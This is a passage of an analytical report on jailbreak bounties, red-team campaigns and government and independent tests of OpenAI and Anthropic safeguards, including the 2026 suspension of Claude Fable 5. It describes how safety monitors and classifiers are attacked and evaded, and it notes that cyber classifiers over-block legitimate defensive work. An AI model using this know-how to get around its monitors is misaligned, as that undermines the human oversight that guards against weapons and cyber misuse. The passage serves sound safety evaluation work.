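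OpenAI reused both monitors for GPT-5 without testing them again, according to that model's system card. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced activation classifiers for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers read the main model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. When one detects a pattern that suggests harm, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

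OpenAI reports that its new system catches 94.8% of the dangerous biology in its test set, with figures of 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for answers. The overall figure may count an exchange as caught when either check flags it. In that case, only 1.3% would escape if the two checks failed independently. The actual share is 5.2%, four times as high, which suggests that the checks tend to miss the same things.

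### Red teaming before the bounties

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to attack it through the API. Over ten days, they worked about 380 hours in total and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of the 46 contained specific information that someone developing a weapon could put to practical use, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

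In a larger campaign, participants on Gray Swan's platform, where people compete to break AI models, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten from each. It concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and the other two were grading errors. Even if the 60 had been chosen at random, finding none that evaded the monitor would be compatible with an evasion rate of up to about 5%, or 14 of the 277 reports.

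FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 and found one possible way past the monitoring, but using it badly degraded the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI allowed to read the monitor's reasoning, found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of the safeguards.

OpenAI's claim that the monitor "would have blocked" a jailbreak has the same weakness as Anthropic's tests on recorded prompts, because the attackers had no chance to adapt. In a bounty on the released product, participants can see what gets blocked and try again.

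Both system cards also include the bounty in their safety argument. OpenAI concedes that someone may find a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considers the risk acceptable because such jailbreaks should be hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and it expects the bounty and its repair process to deal with any that become public. OpenAI first made this argument for ChatGPT agent, before the bounty's participants had started testing.

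### Four programmes under one kind of secrecy

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Continuing programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 17 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Testing | from 29 July 2025 | from 16 September 2025 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | no end date |
| Questions | ten, biology and chemistry | ten, biology and chemistry | five, biology | number unpublished |
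| Rule | one prompt, clean chat | one prompt, clean chat, no moderation | one prompt, clean chat, no moderation | universal jailbreak, details unpublished |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July | $50,000 |
| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | none listed | none listed |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the first set of rules, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several different prompts. OpenAI could also choose to pay smaller amounts for partial wins, and kept that option in every later programme.

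OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the rewards and the number of questions, but also required the winning prompt to work "without prompting moderation". Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the challenge to five questions and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop application for OpenAI's coding agent. Testing began on 28 April, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

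In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that contest into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 for the remaining 18 days of testing.

The entry process has changed little between programmes. OpenAI invites people from a vetted list and considers applications from others with experience in AI red teaming, security or biology. Applicants to the first two programmes had to submit a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. All participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three programmes covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A winner would therefore probably need permission to disclose the win.

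People outside these programmes have no obvious way to get paid for a biology jailbreak. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. Someone who finds a jailbreak without joining a private programme has signed no agreement and can publish it. OpenAI's repair team watches social media for jailbreaks published this way.

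### One prompt is a stricter test than one strategy

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5 describe the contest as a search for "a single jailbreak strategy", which is also how Anthropic defined success in its demo. The rules that entrants receive are stricter, requiring one universal jailbreaking *prompt*. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does not mention the difference.

Under a one-strategy rule, an attacker can adjust the wording for each question and keep trying until it works. Under a one-prompt rule, the same wording has to work on every question. Suppose a wording has a chance p of working on any one question, and all successes are independent. An attacker who may reword freely needs 1/p tries per question on average, or n/p for n questions. If a single wording has to succeed n times in a row, and every failure means starting again with a new one, the expected number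 of tries is

(p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

| Chance that a wording works on one question | Ten questions, one strategy | Ten questions, one prompt | Five questions, one strategy | Five questions, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 tries | 2,046 tries | 10 tries | 62 tries |
| 80% | 12.5 | 42 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

The rule makes a large difference to an unreliable attack but almost none to a very reliable one. It also matters less with five questions than with ten, so the GPT-5.5 contest may have been considerably easier to win in this respect, though nobody outside it knows how hard the new questions were. The calculation probably exaggerates the difference between the rules because it treats successes as independent, whereas a prompt that works on one question tends to work on others.

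Entrants also had to start from a clean chat, so they could not first lead the model towards the subject over a long conversation, as participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty had tried to do. From September 2025 the attack also had to avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI blocked Gray Swan's participants once every four messages on average. At that rate, someone would get through five messages without a block about 24% of the time, and ten messages about 6% of the time. A finished jailbreak should do better than the average attempt. OpenAI's published rules do not explain whether blocks during earlier attempts count against an entrant or only those in the winning run.

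Asking for a single prompt makes sense because an unskilled attacker who found one online could paste it into a new chat without being flagged. If someone found such a prompt, OpenAI would have to treat it as urgent.

But if nobody won under this rule, that would be weaker evidence of robustness than if nobody won under Anthropic's. A patient attacker can use a separate prompt for each question, as Tagliabue and Aldana effectively did in Anthropic's demo. OpenAI's first two contests offered a $10,000 prize for this approach. After OpenAI removed that prize, only the discretionary awards covered the contest's most relevant measure of a skilled attacker's chances.

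### No published winner, and no published failure

OpenAI announced the continuing programme nearly a year after the first participants began testing. In the announcement, it did not name a winner or mention any partial award or any flaw that a participant helped to fix. The company does not appear to have announced any of these elsewhere.

OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about whether anyone won. Anthropic advertised its contests that ended without a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI would presumably be glad to do the same, so its silence could suggest that somebody won. But a company may also keep quiet about a successful defence because boasting attracts attackers or because few people entered, and about a win because the repair is unfinished. If OpenAI would have stayed silent equally often in both cases, outsiders can't use its silence to judge which one occurred.

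Embarrassment is also a poor explanation, since OpenAI has published serious failures that government testers found in its safeguards. It may see the bounty only as a way to find flaws to fix, and see no need to report on it.

The doubled reward is just as ambiguous, and OpenAI did not explain it. Perhaps nobody had won and $25,000 was not attracting enough effort, or somebody had won and OpenAI expected the repaired system to take longer to break. OpenAI may also have been competing with Anthropic, which by then offered a maximum of $35,000 or more, or paying extra because GPT-5.6 was a more capable model.

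OpenAI raised the reward for GPT-5.5 too, which slightly suggests that nobody had yet claimed the $25,000 for the *first* universal jailbreak of that model. However, the new announcement offers a reward for "a universal jailbreak" without limiting it to the first, so OpenAI may now be willing to pay for several. The cut from ten questions to five is no more informative. It could mean that the old challenge was too hard for OpenAI to learn anything from it, or only that the company had dropped chemistry and wanted a shorter test.

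Even a plain statement that nobody had won would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in its biology bounties or how many hours they spent. A contest that nobody won could mean that five people tried for a weekend or that hundreds tried for three months. Anthropic, by contrast, estimated the hours behind its findings of no universal jailbreak.

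### What the secrecy protects

Some of the secrecy is plainly justified. Anyone could use a working jailbreak prompt if it were published, and the answers it produced may contain information that should never become public. Publishing the questions would reveal which steps towards a weapon OpenAI considers most important. Keeping them private also lets the company reuse them on later models without worrying that participants have practised on them.

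The need to fix vulnerabilities is another reason to delay disclosure, since a company that describes an attack before fixing it puts its reputation for openness ahead of its users' safety. But this justifies only a delay, and OpenAI's published terms give no date after which participants may speak publicly.

Neither reason applies to the basic results: how many people took part, how long they worked, whether anyone won, and how quickly OpenAI fixed what they found. OpenAI has released such figures for other tests. For its GPT-5 red team, it gave the number of reports, hours and useful answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reports that the success rate of the best universal jailbreak from its automated search, tested on a set of cybersecurity tasks, fell from 10% to zero after repairs. None of these figures would help anyone repeat an attack.

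Announcing a win and publishing the hours it took would give away little, because OpenAI already writes that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. The company could still object that the announcement would encourage attackers by showing that a universal jailbreak exists, and that they would learn from the hours how much work one takes. But a large number of hours might discourage them.

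Withholding the results makes the safeguard harder to judge from outside OpenAI. Outsiders can read OpenAI's account of its monitors and red teaming, but they cannot compare its bounty with Anthropic's or check whether the bounty has served the purpose described in the system cards. Other developers cannot learn which broad kinds of attack succeeded. The terms may also put off academic researchers, who usually need to publish their work.

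For GPT-5.6, OpenAI withheld its most sensitive biological threat scenarios from the public but shared them with a few trusted outside organisations. One of those organisations could examine the bounty's records under the same terms and confirm the number of participants, the hours and the outcome without releasing any prompts.

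## Tests by government institutes and independent researchers, 2025 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, attack companies' safeguards under voluntary agreements. They have inside information that bounty hunters rarely get, including much of what OpenAI keeps from the public. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation that spent 80 hours testing GPT-5, ran the same 1,500 attacks on models from four companies without inside access. It found no universal jailbreak in the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

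### Attackers who can read the monitor's reasoning

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models and the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and they could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI also turned off some layers so that the testers could attack others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. With this access, the testers were closer than participants in any of the bounties to the fully informed attacker that cryptographers assume.

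The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many of the reports described universal jailbreaks, or whether it fixed everything in them.

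Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have helped with these flaws or with the similar programming error in Anthropic's 2024 bounty.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. Near the end of this work, a universal jailbreak of the complete system required sophisticated techniques, and the testers triggered many moderation flags while developing one. On the live service, those flags would probably have led to a ban. UK AISI's successes therefore show that people can beat the classifiers if they are allowed to keep trying. A real attacker could keep trying only by avoiding bans or replacing banned accounts.

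In July 2025 CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The victim was the user, so this was not a jailbreak, and it is weak evidence of how well classifiers block weapons questions. The quick repair also doesn't show that jailbreaks can be fixed as fast, since retraining a classifier on one jailbreak may leave it open to a variation, while a programmer can close a software flaw completely.

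Both institutes also tested several iterations of Anthropic's classifiers, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Xander Davies says his team found, reported and helped fix a number of attacks at both companies.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI wrote in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Bounty participants did less well, with the winning answers in Anthropic's demo averaging about 71% of the helpful-only score. UK AISI's results support Anthropic researchers' view that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that impair the model less.

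The report also compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison is partly between different tasks. The expert found and applied an already public vulnerability against the earlier system, but had to invent a new attack against the later one. Removing publicly known attacks is an improvement, because Anthropic worries mainly about novices who search the internet for a jailbreak, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack has become 40 times harder. The times also measure only how long it took to get the model to comply at a high rate, and UK AISI warns that they do not show whether the answers were accurate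 or usable by a novice.

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The institute's report does not name the two systems or say that the same company made them, so they may come from different developers rather than being an old model and its successor.

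Seven hours is also short compared with the bounty times. The four people or teams who passed every level of Anthropic's demo needed at least 33 hours each, and the universal jailbreaks of its launch classifiers took 27 hours on average. UK AISI may have attacked a weaker system or used an easier test. Its staff also do this work full time for several companies and often have inside information. The time it takes to find a jailbreak in a bounty depends on who enters, so it isn't a fixed property of the classifier.

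Protection also varied widely. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. UK AISI often found that the safeguards within a single model were much easier to get past on subjects other than biology. A company may build a monitor for one kind of misuse and leave the rest to the model's safety training. Some subjects are also easier to block because few people have an innocent reason to ask about them.

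More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using results from a public competition to attack AI agents, UK AISI found that a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its monitor does not, as Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023. UK AISI attributes most of the difference in robustness to how much effort companies put into their defences.

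In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may not remain a good measure for long.

### Cyber safeguards that fell within hours

OpenAI worries about universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity for much the same reason Anthropic does in biology. A serious attack on a computer network takes a model dozens to hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each step would use far more resources and get worse results.

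UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026 after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying whether the final version worked.

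OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, its next flagship model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system, starting on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

UK AISI again had grey-box access, meaning partial knowledge of the system. It could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported before launch,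 but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI also tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An attacker who used one of these cyber jailbreaks would lose almost none of the model's ability, whereas a weapons jailbreak that garbles the chemistry still gives the defender some protection.

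OpenAI's monitors were also weaker here, catching 80.6% of the dangerous material in the company's cyber test set, compared with 94.8% in its biology set. The sets contain different material, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit UK AISI's observation that companies' safeguards are strongest in biology.

All this comes from OpenAI's system card of 9 July 2026, and the institute's blog lists no separate report on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. The card does not give the number of rounds or jailbreaks, or the exact hours. OpenAI did publish a plain account of a failure, which it has not done for any of its biology bounties.

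### The same 1,500 attacks on every model

UK AISI's results are hard to compare across companies because it usually withholds the names of the systems and works with each developer differently. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. FAR.AI tried to address this by attacking every model in the same way.

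For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 using intuition about what tends to work.

The researchers tested each attack on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per domain and continued only if the attack succeeded on at least half. They then tried 24 more, again requiring half. Attacks that passed both stages faced the full set of 72 requests in that domain, and those that succeeded on three quarters of them counted as universal jailbreaks.

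| | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. All four models without one therefore come from the two companies that run the bounties described earlier. The bounties may have helped, but the test can't separate their effect from that of the companies' other spending on safeguards.

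FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak is in one way easier for an attacker to meet than Anthropic's. An attack with an independent 90% chance of success on each request would get answers to all eight questions of an Anthropic bounty in a single run only 43% of the time, but it would almost always succeed on at least three quarters of FAR.AI's 72 requests. This makes it more impressive that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's standard.

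The grading makes the test harder for the attacker, however. Three automated checks had to agree that an answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful information. When people reviewed 600 answers, they found that the grader had wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failures but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those errors fell evenly on every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%:

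0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75

In biology the grader missed 33% of real successes, so an attack that worked every time would score only 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The misses cannot have been spread quite that evenly across attacks, because the expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the grader probably undercounted jailbreaks, which makes the 448 found for Grok 4.5 more worrying and the counts of zero somewhat less reassuring.

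Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, since expert and random attacks tended to do well in the same domains (rank correlation 0.93).

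xAI had improved one domain. Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreaks, where Grok 4.3 had ten, but it had a comparable or greater number in each of the other four.

Attackers can choose which model to use, which limits what any one company's classifiers can prevent, as Willison's test of DeepSeek's model had suggested. Someone refused by Claude can try Grok, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak at $24. Strong safeguards on the most capable models still help if less capable models cannot do the same work. UK AISI argues that such safeguards give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

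### Why FAR.AI calls its result a floor

FAR.AI treats withstanding its attacks as the minimum for any leading model. Other companies have already fixed the weaknesses these attacks exploit, using publicly described methods. Passing shows only that a model withstood these particular attacks, and FAR.AI says it deliberately held some others back.

The most important omission is attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance, including any follow-up messages, and excluded methods that repeatedly query a model and use its answers to improve the next attempt. The expert who chose the 500 combinations did not tailor them to particular models. Even a bounty participant who notices what gets blocked and tries something else adapts more than this test allowed. The researchers also tested the models only in chat, without tools or long agentic tasks.

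Many working jailbreaks could also exist even if 1,000 random attacks found none. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. With over 100 million combinations, 0.3% is more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. An attacker who could tell which combinations came closest to working would not have to search at random.

The figure of over $14,200 reflects this limit. It is a statistical lower bound on the cost of random search that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran. Ten times as many failures would have raised the bound about tenfold, with no change in the model. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are useful for ranking models, since a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to be explained by the details of the calculation, but they are not what a real attacker would pay.

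Researchers who find a worse attack than these may have trouble reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which privately shared its unredacted transcripts with the companies whose models had failed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed the other

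UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. Their results also differed for GPT-5.5, where UK AISI found a jailbreak in six hours and FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attacks.

Timing could explain part of this. UK AISI found its reported jailbreaks before GPT-5.6 Sol launched, and OpenAI worked on mitigating them. FAR.AI's results are for the model as it was in the week of 13 July, a few days after the system card appeared, so it may have faced a stronger system. But UK AISI had found another universal jailbreak after each earlier round of repairs, and it expected this to continue.

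Differences between the attackers explain the results better. UK AISI's experts could see why the monitor had blocked an attempt and adapt the next one. They also tested the model as an agent, which gave them more ways to attack it than a chat window would. FAR.AI's attacks had none of these advantages. Bounty hunters are in between, because they can adapt but usually have to guess why an attempt failed. Skill or better tools can matter even when the target stays the same, as when experts outside Anthropic's bounty found universal jailbreaks in a system that the paid participants had not broken.

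The cost estimates differ just as much. At an assumed $200 an hour, UK AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, while FAR.AI's bound for the strongest models starts at $14,200. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and a criminal spending $1,200 could not.

FAR.AI's test is the better guide to what a novice could do with techniques collected from the internet. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because the attackers in OpenAI's threat model include cybercrime groups and mid-tier states, which can employ people who adapt their methods. These attackers would still lack UK AISI's inside information and would have to avoid being banned. UK AISI could show how much those obstacles matter by timing two equally skilled teams on the same system, one with grey-box access and one with an ordinary account.

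## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the grading of jailbreaks by severity

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government restricted access to it over a reported bypass of its cyber classifiers. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers and restored it on 1 July. The company considered the bypass narrow and harmless, but the government evidently took it more seriously, and they had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and an industry body followed in November.

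### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. On the same day it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic says Fable 5 offers no such unique offensive abilities. The two share an underlying model, so that claim depends on Fable 5's safeguards.

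In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, here meaning a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's attacks in July did not produce one either. Anthropic did not give the exact number of hours or say how many lesser bypasses the testers found, so outsiders cannot turn the claim into an estimate like those for the 2024 bounty.

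The company still expected some bypasses. It planned to keep ordinary ones narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and catch successful attackers through monitoring. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could do this monitoring.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

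According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The firm describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The government said little else in public. Anthropic said that the government's letter cited national security without giving details, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

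Anthropic's account changed somewhat between June 12 and June 30. Anthropic first described the technique as little more than giving the model a particular program's code and asking it to fix the flaws. It said the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. In the second account, Anthropic attributed the report to Amazon researchers and added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Exploit code is more serious than a list of known flaws, but Anthropic still regarded writing it as routine defensive work.

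Most of the outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties. She told Techzine she was the only external expert to have read the report. Techzine reported that the jailbreak was surprisingly simple and that the researchers had given the models code with flaws from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This supports Anthropic's description of the request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who generally want companies to take outside reports more seriously, also call it only "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

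The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost nineteen days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording leaves open what officials had feared. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

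### What other models could do

Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

If the comparison is sound, anyone could have obtained these results from a model that was not suspended. However, Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion and did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the comparison.

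Even with better documentation, the comparison would be limited, because the Amazon researchers used flaws that people had already found, and a test on easy flaws doesn't show whether a model can find harder ones. An attacker would gain a great deal if the same request also got past the classifiers when the code contained a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find, but the published accounts do not describe a test of this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That may be true of everything in the report, but it doesn't show what would happen with a harder flaw.

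This is probably the best argument for the government's concern, although the government does not appear to have made it publicly. It would justify an urgent test of the technique on harder code. It is less clear that it justified withdrawing a commercial product before anyone ran that test. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in use has narrow jailbreaks. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out the process and the technical grounds.

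### The line between fixing code and attacking it

A chemical weapons classifier can usually rely on the content of an exchange, because instructions for making mustard gas are dangerous whoever reads them. In cybersecurity, the same text can be harmless or harmful depending on who owns the code and whether the owner has agreed to have it tested.

Suppose that for every attacker who asks a model to find the flaws in a program, 1,000 programmers send the same request about their own code. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot tell the attacker from the programmers, so it can block the attacker only by blocking all of them. Better training could help only if the requests differed in wording or in what the user went on to do with the results.

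After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | block until Anthropic can restrict access to known legitimate users |
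| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, analysing logs | allow |

The behaviour in the Amazon report could fall under three of these four categories. Fixing known flaws is benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use. Writing code that exploits a flaw looks like exploit development, which Anthropic classes as high-risk dual use and intends to block. Anthropic describes the whole report as routine defensive work, which fits the first two categories much better than the third.

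A disputed output can have two causes. An attacker may have defeated a classifier that was meant to block the request, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Or the classifier may have worked as intended, but someone else thinks the developer's policy allows too much. Retraining can fix the first problem, but the second requires an agreement about what the model should do. Without that agreement, retraining only changes what the classifier blocks to satisfy whoever complained.

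The border between the two dual-use categories is especially hard to enforce because it depends on what other models can do. Whether a flaw is difficult to find depends on both the code and the other models available, and neither may be apparent from a request to check a program. The classifier also has to block or allow the request while the search is still going on. The border will move whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a request that Anthropic was right to block in June might be one it should allow by December.

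Testers can avoid some of this by settling on a list of forbidden requests beforehand. UK AISI did so when it attacked GPT-5.5 with malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. The Amazon report had no agreed list that was made public, which is partly why its meaning was easy to dispute.

### A wider safety margin

To handle unclear cases, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic grades a jailbreak as minor if it gets an answer to a request inside the margin, as narrow and harmful if it unblocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and as universal if it unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It grades every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

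If attackers usually get only a little way past the boundary where a system starts refusing requests, the developer can usually keep them from dangerous material by setting that boundary well before it. But this margin means the system also refuses many harmless requests, which makes small bypasses more common. Someone who gets an answer to one of these requests has technically beaten the safeguard and can report a jailbreak. The number of reported jailbreaks could therefore rise after the developer makes the model safer.

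To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. It stops that technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. As in Anthropic's 2025 test of rapid response, a high block rate against the reported technique does not show how well the classifier would block modified versions of it.

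When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so someone who tries the Amazon technique today may get a similar result from it. That is consistent with the company's view that these outputs were harmless. It also means the repair did very little to hinder an attacker who wanted only what was in the report. The repair would be more useful if it also stopped people from using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

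Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags programmers' harmless coding and debugging more often, but it gave no refusal rate from before or after the change. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much usefulness was lost to reach the 99% figure. Anthropic had published refusal rates for its weapons classifiers to a thousandth of a percentage point. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that many security practitioners say the classifiers obstruct legitimate defensive work and research.

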